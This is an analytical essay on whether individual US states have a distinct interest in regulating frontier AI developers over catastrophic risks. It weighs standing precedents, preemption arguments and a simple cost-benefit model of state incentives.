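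Precaution can still be a sound reason to act. If the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent in the expert survey were real, it would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If all of those deaths were in the United States and spread evenly across its population, about 140 would be in California, which has nearly 12 per cent of the population. The UK government has acted on similar reasoning, with £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more.

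How much evidence a government needs should depend on what it wants to do. A duty to publish safety tests is easier to defend on precautionary grounds than a ban on releasing a model, because it places a fairly light burden on developers and would help fill the gaps in the evidence.

Uplift depends on the model and the person using it, and hardly at all on where that person lives. Better evidence of uplift would strengthen the case for regulating AI, but equally for every state and for Congress.

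## What makes a regulatory interest distinct

If the evidence on uplift gives every state the same reason to regulate AI, whether any one state still has a distinct interest in doing so depends on what "distinct" means. People use the word in at least four senses.

A block of flats shows the difference. Everyone who lives there has a *real* interest in preventing a fire, which is no less real because their neighbours are also in danger. A man in a wheelchair on the top floor has a *greater* interest because he would find it hardest to escape. The woman whose flat contains the boiler has an interest that is *different in kind*, because she can prevent a fire in a way the others cannot and would be to blame if she neglected the boiler. Each resident also has an *exclusive* interest in the colour of their own bedroom walls, which affects nobody else.

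For a state, the four senses are:

- A *real* interest: the state has something at stake, whether or not other states have the same thing at stake.
- A *greater* interest: the state has more at stake for each resident than other states do.
- An interest *different in kind*: the state has a type of reason to regulate that others lack, and not just a stronger version of the same reason.
- An *exclusive* interest: no other government has a good enough reason to regulate the same conduct.

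A state can have a real interest that is none of the other three. Suppose a virus would kill one person in a thousand in every state. Vermont has about 650,000 people, so about 650 would die there. Those deaths would matter to Vermont, but its residents would be in no more danger than anyone else, and it would suffer the same kind of loss as other states. California would lose about 39,000 people, but only because it has more residents, so its larger total is just its share of an interest every state has. This is why the definition of a greater interest compares states per resident.

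Much of the disagreement over state AI laws comes from starting with one sense of "distinct" and finishing with another. Some people who want Congress to decide start by observing that an epidemic would hit every state alike, so no state's interest is greater than or different from another's. They conclude that the states have no interest of their own, which would mean that Vermont has no interest in preventing 650 deaths in Vermont. Some people who want the states to decide start from the fact that each state does have its own interest. They conclude that a state may set the rules for a company with customers everywhere, which needs a much stronger argument.

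In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) quotes the sponsor of a New York AI bill, who said it would protect "everyone in the city, state, country, and world". He objects that states are claiming authority to defend the interest of the whole nation, even when this restricts people who live elsewhere. That is a fair objection to the sponsor's mention of the country and the world, which the New York legislature does not represent, but it does not apply to New York's interest in the safety of New Yorkers.

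### Suing over harm from outside

American courts have had to decide for more than a century whether a state has its own stake in harm that comes from elsewhere. Anyone who sues in federal court needs *standing*, which roughly means a concrete injury of one's own that the court could remedy. A state that sues because its residents are in danger does so as *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country".

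In 1901 the U.S. Supreme Court let Missouri go ahead with a suit against Illinois over Chicago's plan to send its sewage through an artificial channel into rivers that join the Mississippi about 43 miles above St. Louis. Missouri feared typhoid, and the Court reasoned that a state is the proper party to defend its inhabitants when something threatens their health. An independent country could have negotiated with Illinois or, if that failed, gone to war. Missouri had given up both options when it joined the Union, so it was entitled to go to court instead. The Court noted that contagious diseases might spread from the river towns through the whole state, and it did not make Missouri wait for anyone to fall ill.

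Missouri then lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri v. Illinois* (1906). The channel had been open for several years by then, and yearly typhoid deaths in St. Louis had risen from 131 in 1899 to 281 in 1903, but they had been 441 in 1892, long before the channel opened. Missouri's experts poured 107 barrels of a traceable bacterium into the channel and found three specimens at the St. Louis water intake about a month later. Illinois's experts hung typhoid germs in the river in porous sacs and concluded that they died within three or four days, too soon to complete the 357-mile journey. Missouri's own towns were also discharging sewage above the intake. The Court held that it should intervene between states only when a case is "of serious magnitude, clearly and fully proved", and that Missouri's case did not meet this standard.

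In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Company* (1907), Georgia sued in the U.S. Supreme Court over sulphurous fumes from copper works just across the Tennessee line, which were killing its forests and crops. Tennessee had refused Georgia's request to stop the pollution. Georgia owned very little of the damaged land, but Justice Holmes wrote that its interest in its land and air was "independent of and behind the titles of its citizens". Georgia still had to show that people beyond its control were causing damage on a considerable scale, and it did. Justice Harlan agreed with the result but objected to treating a state differently from a private person. He thought Georgia should win because it had proved its case.

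The U.S. Supreme Court's *Alfred L. Snapp & Son, Inc. v. Puerto Rico* (1982) explains more exactly what kind of interest a state needs to sue on behalf of its residents. Puerto Rico, which the Court treated as a state for this purpose, had accused Virginia apple growers of violating federal law by turning away Puerto Rican workers in favour of foreign ones. A lower court had dismissed the case because only 787 jobs were at stake in a population of close to three million, but the Supreme Court allowed it to proceed. A state may not sue just to pursue particular residents' private claims, but it may sue to protect the health and well-being of its residents in general, including their economic well-being. The injury must affect a substantial part of the population, counting indirect effects such as the stigma of being treated as inferior workers.

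The Court called Puerto Rico's interest in fighting discrimination "peculiarly strong", because discrimination so often follows ethnic lines. It added that any state whose residents faced the same treatment could sue. So the Court thought Puerto Rico's interest was stronger than other states' but of the same kind, and it did not suggest that standing depended on that extra strength.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2007) dealt with a harm that everyone shares. Massachusetts and others had asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused, and argued that climate change does such widespread harm that nobody had standing to sue. The Court held that Massachusetts had no less of an interest just because the risks were "widely shared".

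This is the closest the Court has come, in these four disputes, to saying that a shared danger is still a state's own concern. But the Court also relied on circumstances that would be missing from many AI cases. Massachusetts owned much of its coast, including dozens of parks and beaches, and the sea had begun to cover it. Congress had given people a right to challenge the agency's refusal, which made standing easier to establish. The Court said a state in this position deserves "special solicitude", and the Chief Justice complained in dissent that the majority had made up a new doctrine. A state that feared an epidemic would have no eroding coastline to cite, though it might be able to cite the public hospitals it owns.

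All of this applies to American states. When Mexico tried to sue in the same capacity, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld Mexico's dismissal from the case.

### Why standing is not authority

Standing lets a state ask a court to apply existing law, but a state needs regulatory authority to make new law. Georgia had standing to sue the copper companies, but its legislature could not have written rules for smelters in Tennessee.

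A state's claim to standing may be strongest when it has little power to address the harm itself. In the Puerto Rico case, the U.S. Supreme Court suggested asking whether the state, "if it could", would probably address the injury by making a law, which allows for cases where it cannot. In the Massachusetts climate case, the Court noted that the state could not invade Rhode Island to cut emissions there or negotiate a treaty with China, and that federal law might preempt its rules on cars. The Court let it sue partly to make up for those lost powers. A lawyer who cites this case to argue that California may regulate AI developers can therefore show that California has an interest, but must still show that it has the power.

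A state can also have authority to regulate where it would lose a lawsuit. In its 1901 decision, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that state quarantine laws are valid until Congress displaces them. Before closing its border to goods from New Orleans, Texas did not have to prove to a judge that a particular ship carried yellow fever.

The difference matters for AI because the evidence is so uncertain. A state that asked a federal court to stop the sale of a model would have to rely on studies like the 2025 laboratory trial, which found no clear benefit to beginners, and it would probably lose, as Missouri did in 1906. But a legislature can act on a reasonable worry, as Missouri's could have done by requiring its own towns to treat their sewage.

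### Five things that might set a state apart

So a state can fairly easily establish a real interest. To claim more, it has to point to something that sets it apart from other states. Five candidates come up often, and the table shows which of the four senses each satisfies.

| Candidate | Real | Greater | Different in kind | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state hosts the developers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
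| Its hospitals and emergency services respond first | Yes | No | Different from the national government's interest, but not from other states' | No |
| Its people or industries are more exposed | Yes | Yes | Occasionally | No |
| Its voters accept less risk | Yes | Yes, by their own judgement | No | No |
| No federal rule protects its people | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the five is exclusive to one state, because an epidemic that threatens one state's residents also threatens people elsewhere, whose governments also have a reason to prevent it.

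### Hosting the developers

Bommasani and colleagues write that California has "both the capability and responsibility" to help keep AI safe because so many of the leading companies are there. The capability is practical, since California's officials can visit an office in San Francisco and protect an engineer there who reports a problem. The responsibility is moral, since a state that could control a dangerous activity, and that collects taxes from it, shares the blame if it lets the activity hurt people elsewhere. A state without developers has neither, so its interest in regulating is different in kind from that of a state that hosts them.

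But a host state that can stop a harm does not necessarily have more to lose from it than other states do, and its rules affect people who cannot vote there. If California made a company delay a model, a hospital in Ohio would have to wait for it too. Frazier treats protection from rules that people had no role in shaping as one of the basic conditions of a working union.

This is the most serious objection to regulation by the host state, but it applies equally when the host does nothing. People in Georgia had no vote on how Tennessee treated its copper companies, and they had to live with the fumes. Likewise, if California leaves a careless developer alone, it makes that choice for people in Ohio too.

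The host state may not be the regulator that other states would pick. The copper companies' lawyers told the Court that thousands of people lived in the prosperous towns that had grown up around the works. A government that answers to such residents has a motive to be lenient, and so does California. Its responsibility gives it a reason to be strict with developers, but its economic interest may favor leniency.

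A state can also quickly stop being a developer's host. If a developer moved its staff and computers from California to Texas, Californians would be in as much danger as before, but California would have lost its special position as host.

### Responding first

When people fall ill, they go to a local hospital. State and local laboratories did much of the testing during the anthrax scare, even in states such as Idaho that had no cases. The national government pays for part of a response but does not run most of the ambulances or hospitals.

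This makes the states' interest different in kind from the national government's, but every state shares it, since every state has hospitals to run. It therefore gives some support to the argument that Congress cannot speak for the states on this subject, but none to the argument that New York has a better claim than Idaho.

A sceptic would say that response costs are a reason to fund laboratories and ask Congress for money, and have little to do with software. Most of the preparation is necessary anyway, since a state that prepares well for a natural epidemic has done much of what a deliberate one requires. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar point about St. Louis, which had to filter its water because of Missouri's own sewage, whatever Chicago did.

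A state that pays for emergency response has a good reason to care about prevention, because preventing a disaster usually costs less than responding to one. A state health department that learned early about a flaw in a widely used model could also warn its laboratories. This is a strong argument for requiring developers to report dangerous incidents to state officials, but a fairly weak one for letting a state decide when a company may release a model.

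### Greater exposure

Some states would lose more than others, for example New York in a chemical attack or a cattle-raising state in an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. These are differences of degree, but they can become differences of kind if a state has an industry or a type of land that others lack. Massachusetts relied on its coast in this way, and a landlocked state would have needed to rely on a different injury.

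States differ most in their exposure to the harms for which the case for regulating AI is weakest. A chemical attack would hurt one city, so a state's exposure depends heavily on which city an attacker would choose, but there is hardly any public evidence on how much AI helps people make chemical weapons. There is more evidence on viruses, but a virus that passed easily between people would reach every state. Some states would still lose a larger share of their people than others, as happened with COVID-19. It is hard to predict which ones, because that depends on the disease and on how officials respond.

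Almost any state could also point to some way it is unusually exposed. One has crowded trains, another has remote towns with no hospital, and a third has many elderly residents. If each of these gives a state a distinct interest, nearly every state has one, and calling an interest distinct no longer sets a state apart.

It seems acceptable to say that some states have a greater interest in regulating than others, as long as nobody treats that interest as a right to decide. States with earthquakes have stricter building codes than states without them, and nobody thinks this strange. But a building code applies to buildings in one place, while a company usually offers the same AI model everywhere. Someone who attacks New York may have used the model in another state, so New York cannot get the extra protection it needs just by changing what the company sells to New Yorkers.

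### Voters who accept less risk

Two states might face the same danger and reasonably disagree about how much to give up to avoid it. Many people in Georgia may have profited from the copper works, so stopping its fumes could have hurt some of them. But the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that whether Georgia was doing its own citizens more harm than good "is for her to determine". The Court also accepted that people outside the state might suffer as a result.

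A more cautious state gives the same harm more weight, so its interest is greater by its own standards. But claims that a particular state is more cautious need evidence. A 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, found that 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent were optimistic or excited. These results show a divided public, but without the same survey in other states, they cannot show that Californians accept less risk than people elsewhere.

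A preference is also not always enough to justify imposing costs on others. Frazier describes a Wisconsin law that kept long trucks off the state's roads. Wisconsin could not show that the law made anyone safer, and its last-resort argument, that people wanted the law, did not persuade the Supreme Court.

Different preferences are one of the main reasons to have separate states. Letting states act on those preferences works well when the people who vote for caution also bear its downsides. If Vermont required safety tests before a company could sell a model there, and some companies stayed away, Vermonters would lose the use of those models and could vote to change the law.

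But Vermonters might make that sacrifice and get very little for it. If someone in another state used the same model to start an epidemic, the disease would reach Vermont anyway. When a harm spreads everywhere, cautious voters cannot gain much extra safety within their own borders. They need the developer to take more care everywhere, which puts them back in conflict with less cautious voters in other states.

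### The absence of a federal rule

The last candidate, and the one politicians mention most, is the lack of federal action. Governor Newsom has said that states "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before they act. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that the lack of a coherent national framework leaves a gap in public accountability, and that states are useful places to try out solutions. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

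The absence of a federal rule leaves every state equally unprotected, so it cannot distinguish one state from another. It also differs from the other candidates because it makes a state's existing stake in preventing an attack more urgent rather than creating a new one. That urgency would fade if Congress passed an adequate law.

Frazier argues that Congress's failure to act is not an invitation for states to regulate. His main example is an Arizona law that limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars. Congress had considered regulating train lengths but had not done so. The Supreme Court still struck down the law because the railways needed one rule for the whole country. The argument is part of his broader case for leaving some subjects to the national government alone.

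However, the Arizona ruling was about the burden on the railways, and the Court accepted that Arizona had a genuine interest in safety. Quarantine law supports the opposite view, since states were free to act there until Congress displaced them. So the silence of Congress proves little either way. The Senate vote proves little more, because declining to stop the states from regulating AI is not the same as endorsing what they might do.

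### Two imaginary states

In the opening example, the company was in state A and the people who died were in state D. Real states tend to have several reasons to regulate at once, and changing the example in a few ways separates them.

Suppose first that D has no AI company, its people are exactly as exposed as the average American, and its voters have ordinary views about risk. D then has a real interest in preventing an epidemic, but no other interest in regulating. Does that count as a distinct regulatory interest?

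If D, an average state, has no interest in preventing an epidemic, then neither does any other average state. Fifty states with no interest would then add up to a nation with an enormous one. Defenders of national authority can avoid this odd result by saying that each state does have an interest, but that the states should pursue it together through Congress. That position is reasonable, but it concerns who should decide, and those who hold it accept that D has something at stake.

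Whether D should pass its own law is a harder question. If 49 states already required developers to publish their safety tests, an identical law in D would add paperwork and protect almost nobody. If no other state required it, D's law might be the only reason a developer published anything. D has the same interest in both cases, but its law is more useful in the second. Critics of overlapping state laws are often right that another one would do little good, but that doesn't mean the state has no reason to care.

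Now suppose that A hosts every developer in the country and would suffer no more than any other state. A's interest is no greater than D's, but it is different in kind, because only A can reach the developers' offices and staff. If everyone in A were immune to the virus, A would have nothing to fear from an epidemic, and it would lose jobs under a strict law. It would still seem wrong for A to let its companies be careless, for the same reason that it was wrong for Tennessee to ignore the fumes drifting into Georgia.

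That moral reason fits awkwardly with the police power, which exists to protect a state's own residents. In practice California can avoid the problem because Californians are also at risk, so the state can regulate developers to protect them and benefit everyone else as a by-product. A state that hosted developers but faced no risk itself would find it harder to show that the law protected its residents.

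D's position gives somebody a reason to regulate the developers, and A's position is a reason for A to do it. Neither settles who should have the final say, because A has the means to regulate but also a motive to go easy on its companies, while D has every motive to be strict but little control over what happens in A. D can ask A to act, as Georgia asked Tennessee, but A can refuse. Georgia could then sue because the fumes were already killing its trees. D would be complaining about an epidemic that has not happened, so its realistic choices are to set conditions on what the developers sell in D or to press Congress for a national rule.

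## The argument that nationwide harms belong to the national government

If state D can do little on its own, pressing Congress for a national rule is an obvious choice. Some writers think it should be the only one, and that no state should make rules about how companies build AI models. Their argument has five steps:

1. The harm is national.
2. No state has a special stake in preventing it.
3. A state rule on how companies build models binds people in every other state.
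4. The national government has the intelligence and expertise for the job, and the states do not.
5. So the national government alone should regulate how companies build models.

No single writer defends all five steps in this form. Ball and Rozenshtein argue mostly that California can decide for everyone else and that it lacks expertise. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, starts from the claim that some dangers are national by nature. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, accepts that claim for catastrophic risks but opposes broad preemption.

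The concerns are older than AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress has overridden state laws on a new technology, it has generally done so to stop conflicting laws from splitting up a national industry, to restrain a state that was imposing its preferences on the rest of the country, or to use federal expertise.

### Whether the harm is national

In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier argues that the federal government alone is responsible for matters that affect the country's economic and political stability. He says the founders wanted a stronger national government to handle emergencies such as contagion, war and economic collapse. His main AI example is biological weapons, which he says AI has made easier to create and use while defences have lagged behind.

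An easily transmitted virus could cause harm nationwide, but a chlorine attack or a dirty bomb would do its physical harm in one area. If authority to regulate depends on how far the harm spreads, the states should keep authority over AI that helps people make chemical weapons. Contagion is also a weak example of a purely national matter, because states ran their own quarantines for much of American history.

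Frazier could answer that a chemical attack on New York would threaten national security even if the gas reached nobody outside the city. It probably would, but that would not make the matter exclusively federal. Oklahoma tried Terry Nichols for murder over the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing even after a federal court had convicted him.

Fiefia also draws his line at catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but it is hard for a rule about models to separate those risks from local ones. The same model could help with an attack that stays inside Salt Lake City or one that spreads to Denver, and a developer would take many of the same precautions against both.

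His own bill, HB 286, did not follow the line either, since its duties resembled California's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate. Keith reports that Fiefia plans to bring it back. In June 2026, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws.

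Perhaps he means that Congress should take over catastrophic risks once it is ready, and that states should act until then. That position would be consistent, but it would depend on what Congress has done rather than on how far the harm spreads.

### Whether a state needs a special stake

Ball and Rozenshtein say their most fundamental objection is that one state's view of the right trade-off between risk and progress may not represent the country's. If California has no more to lose from an epidemic than Ohio does, they see no reason for California's legislature to decide that trade-off for both states.

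But a nationwide harm also harms the residents of each state. Burglary happens all over the country, and Ohio still has a legitimate role in preventing it in Ohio.

Ball and Rozenshtein can accept all of this and still object that Ohioans have as much at stake as Californians but cannot vote for California's legislators. Ohio's burglary laws don't raise this problem because they apply only to what people do in Ohio. Their objection therefore depends less on whether California's stake is special than on whether its rules reach people in other states.

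### Rules that reach beyond the state

In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states. Kevin Frazier thinks AI is different. A farmer can build separate pens for pigs to be sold in California, but a company cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he says each training run may last several months. If one state's rule changes or delays the training, it changes or delays the model for everyone.

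This is the best part of the national argument, but it applies to some rules much better than others. The California and New York laws mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. A company can do both for every state without training a second model, especially since the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock wrote in *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers. Weinberg calls the cost of complying with state laws a "rounding error" for companies of this size, though he offers no figures.

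The number of state laws is also a misleading measure of how much they conflict. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites a count of 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, of which only 33 regulate how private businesses develop or use AI. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, did give Keith's panel an example of a real conflict, but it comes from online safety, not catastrophic risk. Some laws make companies verify users' ages and also restrict the personal information they would need to do it.

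Supporters of preemption reply that the rules may become stricter. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" under oath that their models could not cause certain catastrophes. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, has predicted that mandatory audits, which he dropped from California's current law, may return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Ball and Rozenshtein oppose waiting to see whether the rules tighten, because companies invest years in advance.

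They would let states regulate many uses of AI, such as hiring or customer service, but preempt state rules on the models themselves. Frazier proposes much the same division. It works well for a harm like unfair hiring, because a state can protect local job applicants by regulating local employers. But the rules that would best protect a state's residents from an epidemic are also the ones that most affect outsiders, so the division works badly there.

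### Intelligence and expertise

When Ball and Rozenshtein wrote in 2024, California had a $60 billion budget deficit and could offer only state salaries to the specialists it would have needed. They also asked how state legislators could weigh safety against national security without access to classified intelligence. The Fox News opinion piece *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026) also argues that preventing the most serious risks requires expertise and classified systems that only the federal government has.

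Bullock opposes broad preemption but agrees that the federal government needs expertise. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that AI may have extremely serious implications for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Serious regulation may then be necessary, and only the federal government could realistically carry it out. It cannot build up the necessary staff and knowledge in a few months, so it should start now.

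Bullock illustrates what states lack with an Illinois law that requires outside audits of frontier developers. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, the law's standards are vague, and no state agency has explicit power to fill in the details. He expects auditors to compete to be the least troublesome. A federal agency could license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest.

But the national government may not use its capacity to regulate. Bullock favours a federal scheme, much of which the Commerce Department would run, but he notes that Howard Lutnick, who leads the department, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. On Keith's panel, Alan Butler of EPIC questioned whether existing federal agencies have the necessary expertise and coordination.

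State officials can also do many useful tasks without access to secrets. They can check whether a company has published a safety plan, or protect an employee who reports a danger. They would have more trouble judging whether the plan was good enough. The gap in expertise is a strong reason for the federal government to run the tests and set technical standards, but a weaker reason to stop states from requiring disclosure.

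The government with the expertise does not have to make every decision. In *Environmental Federalism*, the economist Wallace Oates suggests that a national agency can study the damage from local pollution and the cost of controlling it, while local governments set the standards. A federal AI laboratory could similarly share its findings with states, although some findings would have to stay classified.

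### When Congress does not act

Even if the preceding points were true, they would show only that Congress should regulate AI models. The claim that Congress *alone* should do so matters most when Congress has not acted. Frazier, who denies that federal inaction invites states to step in, cites Robert Cooter and Neil Siegel, legal scholars who read the Constitution as giving Congress power over problems that the states cannot solve separately. Their theory explains why Congress may act, but it takes a further argument to show that a state may not.

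Ball and Rozenshtein suggest that inaction by Congress can itself be a decision. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators published a plan that called for $32 billion for AI research but only asked committees to study when developers should have to test a model before releasing it. On this reading, a state that passes a strict law is overriding a national choice.

Wiener calls it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing too. Weinberg points out that Congress has never passed a general privacy law in the history of the internet. In December 2026, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass comprehensive AI legislation within a year. If Congress seldom passes technology laws, its failure to pass one on AI is poor evidence that it wanted no law.

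The 2024 plan is also less informative now, because the executive branch has begun to intervene. According to Bullock, the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. He expects more such improvised decisions if Congress passes nothing. That weakens the argument from representation, because Ohioans' members of Congress had no more say in the Fable 5 decision by vote than Ohioans have in Sacramento.

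Ball has since proposed a compromise in *Be It Enacted*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks. In exchange, for three years states could not pass new AI laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. A state licensing scheme for dangerous models does not clearly fall under any of these four topics, though Ball also writes that states could not require developers to change their systems to serve local customers.

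The proposal keeps ordinary liability law, most of which state courts apply. In 2024 Ball and Rozenshtein wanted to limit the states' power to hold developers liable for what users do. Ball now says he has changed his mind about the value of liability law, so even a leading advocate of preemption would let state courts award compensation after a harm.

### Bullock's case for narrow preemption

Bullock agrees with a good deal of the national argument. He thinks frontier AI development is largely a matter of interstate commerce, which the federal government would mostly regulate in an ideal world. He disagrees about when Congress should preempt state laws and how many it should remove. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

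1. Any important new technology needs some state rules and some federal ones.
2. Nobody can tell early on which government should deal with which problem, because nobody yet knows what the problems will be.
3. State laws, court cases and federal responses gradually supply that knowledge.
4. A broad early ban on state laws stops the learning. It also makes a federal law less likely, because the people who want preemption no longer have to offer any federal rules to get it.
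5. Congress should therefore work out its own rule first and then preempt only the state laws on that subject, for a short time.

Electricity is one of his examples. In the 1880s, power stations had to be within a few miles of their customers, and cities did most of the regulating until states began to take over in 1907. Once companies could send power over long distances, Congress took charge of interstate transmission and wholesale sales in 1935 and left retail sales to the states. A legislator in 1890 could hardly have divided authority this way, because there was no interstate market to regulate.

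Bullock would let a federal AI law on transparency and whistleblowers replace state laws on those two subjects, but not state rules on self-driving cars. He thinks two years of preemption might be short enough and that Ball's three may be too long, since ChatGPT was not yet public three years before Bullock wrote.

He applied this test to a House draft in 2026. He thought it would have been "a very reasonable compromise" to exchange state laws on catastrophic risk for strong federal rules on the same subject. But the draft covered any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and he thought courts might extend that to child-safety laws that companies could satisfy only by changing how they train their chatbots. He judged that the draft as written would do more harm than good.

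The main objection is that bad state laws may take hold before Congress corrects them. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warns that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Bullock admits that his approach may let some harmful laws take effect, but he expects these laws to strengthen the case for overriding them. There is some evidence for his view in Colorado, where an AI law drew heavy criticism before it took effect and the state replaced it with a lighter one. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time for Congress to act is after conflicting laws start to multiply but before state regulation is deeply entrenched.

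Catastrophic risk is a harder case for Bullock than electricity was. Blackouts and house fires were common enough for governments to learn from them, but deliberate epidemics are so rare that a few years of state laws will not show which law prevents one. Those years could still provide useful information, such as what reporting costs a company and whether anyone reads the reports, but they will not settle how strict the rules should be.

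### The benefits and costs of a state rule

Much of this dispute is about spillovers, the harms and benefits that fall outside a regulator's borders. Daniel Esty's *Revitalizing Environmental Federalism* argues that regulators tend to ignore them, which skews their decisions. A small model shows when this leads a state to regulate too little and when it leads a state to regulate too much.

Suppose a rule would bring the whole country a benefit B and cost it C, measured in the same units. One state receives a share b of the benefit and bears a share c of the cost. The country gains if B > C. A state that cares only about its own residents adopts the rule if bB > cC. California has 12% of the country's population, so if everyone is in equal danger, its share of the benefit is b = 0.12.

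| Case | B | C | b | c | Country's net gain | State's net gain | State's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State bears all the cost | 100 | 20 | 0.12 | 1 | 80 | −8 | Rejects a good rule |
| Cost falls mostly elsewhere | 100 | 150 | 0.12 | 0.05 | −50 | 4.5 | Adopts a bad rule |
| Equal shares, low cost | 100 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 80 | 9.6 | Adopts a good rule |
| Equal shares, high cost | 100 | 150 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −50 | −6 | Rejects a bad rule |

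If the state's taxpayers funded a laboratory that tested models and published the results for everyone, for example, the state would bear all the cost. It would spend 20 to gain 12, so it would not build the laboratory, even though building it would leave the country 80 better off. If a rule mainly hurt companies and investors in other states, most of the cost would fall elsewhere. The state would gain 12 and pay 7.5, while everyone else would gain 88 and pay 142.5.

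The state's test is equivalent to B/C > c/b. A rule is worth having for the country whenever its ratio of benefit to cost, B/C, is above 1, but the state accepts it only when that ratio is above c/b. In the laboratory example, c/b is about 8.3, so the state rejects a rule whose benefits are five times its costs. When most of the cost falls outside the state, c/b is about 0.42, so the state accepts a rule whose benefits are two-thirds of its costs.

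When the state's share of the benefit (b) equals its share of the cost (c), the state makes the same choice as the country, even though 88 per cent of the benefits and costs fall outside it. The same would hold for Vermont. A difference between the two shares therefore distorts a state's decision, but spillovers alone do not.

California probably bears more than 12 per cent of the cost of a strict rule, because so many of the developers' jobs and tax payments are there. The model therefore predicts that California will be too lenient, the opposite of what Ball and Rozenshtein fear. A state with few developers is more likely to be too strict.

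But Ball and Rozenshtein are worried about a difference in judgement, which the model leaves out. Suppose a rule costs the country 150, and Californians think it is worth 200 to the country while everyone else thinks it is worth 100. If California has a 12% share of both the benefit and the cost, it adopts the rule because it expects a benefit of 24 at a cost of 18. People in other states believe they have lost, because they think the rule costs more than it is worth. Forecasts of the danger vary enormously, so such disagreements are likely, and matching a state's share of the cost to its share of the benefit does not resolve them.

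### Waiting for another state

Once one state has acted, the others have less reason to. If California's rule makes a developer more careful everywhere and produces a national benefit of 100, a state with a 12 per cent share of that benefit gets 12 without doing anything. If that state passed an identical law, it might add only 5 to the national benefit, of which the state would receive 0.6. If the law cost the state 1 to enforce, it would not be worth passing.

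A state that expects to benefit from another state's rule can wait for the other to act. Suppose two states would each gain 12 from a rule, and whichever one enforces it must spend 8. A state that acts alone ends up with 4, while the one that waited gets the full 12. Each would rather act alone than have no rule, but would prefer that the other act. They may both hold back, or both may spend 8 on protection that one of them could have provided.

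California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on catastrophic risk despite the incentive to free-ride. Perhaps the laws cost a state little to enforce, or legislators get political credit for passing one regardless of how much it adds to existing laws. States that act later can also add something new, as Illinois did with its audits. Free-riding seems a bigger danger for expensive work such as testing models.

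### Matching the government to the harm

*Fiscal federalism* is the economic study of how to divide powers between levels of government, and much of it builds on a 1972 book by Oates. As *Optimal fiscal federalism* summarises the trade-off, central governments tend to provide the same thing everywhere, even where people want different things, while local governments neglect benefits that spill across their borders. So without spillovers, the local government should decide.

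Oates's best example of excessive uniformity is the federal limit on arsenic in drinking water, which the Environmental Protection Agency tightened in 2000. Meeting the new limit cost less than $1 a year per household in New York City but more than $300 in some small rural districts. He thought the limit may have made sense for the large systems but was wasteful for the small ones. But he wanted a national or global programme for carbon dioxide, which does the same damage wherever it enters the atmosphere.

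If an AI model helped spread a virus, the harm would cross state lines, as it does with carbon dioxide, rather than stay mostly local, as it does with arsenic. Companies already offer much the same model everywhere, so a national rule would sacrifice little local variety. This is probably the best economic argument for leaving the matter to Congress. The main loss under a national rule would be state experimentation, which Oates also valued. He doubted that the country would have had its successful 1990 programme for trading sulphur emissions without earlier state and local experience.

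Another argument for national rules is that states will weaken their own to compete for business, in a "race to the bottom". Oates was sceptical. The Reagan administration handed environmental duties back to the states in the 1980s, and three studies found no such race. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* also rejects the race as a general argument for federal standards, but accepts spillovers as a sound one. The environmental evidence may not apply to AI, because a software company can move more easily than a power station.

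In a 1996 article, Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey called for a *matching principle*, under which the area a harm affects should determine which level of government regulates it. Applied to CBRN weapons, the principle seems to make the national government responsible for regulating the risk of a contagious virus, and the state or city responsible for regulating the risk of a chemical attack. But an easily transmitted virus would spread to other countries, and the United States has only about 4 per cent of the world's people. Strict matching would therefore require a world government to regulate the virus, and no such government exists.

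The principle also goes wrong if it is based only on where the harm falls, and not on where the rule's costs fall. Suppose New York, with about 6 per cent of the population, would suffer half the expected damage from chemical attacks, and bears 6 per cent of the cost of a rule that delays models across the country. Its c/b is 0.06/0.5, or 0.12, so it would adopt the rule even if the national cost were eight times the benefit. When a rule affects the whole country, a local harm can therefore give a state a worse incentive than a nationwide harm would. The problem would largely disappear for a rule on how New York protects its own subway, because New York would also bear most of the cost.

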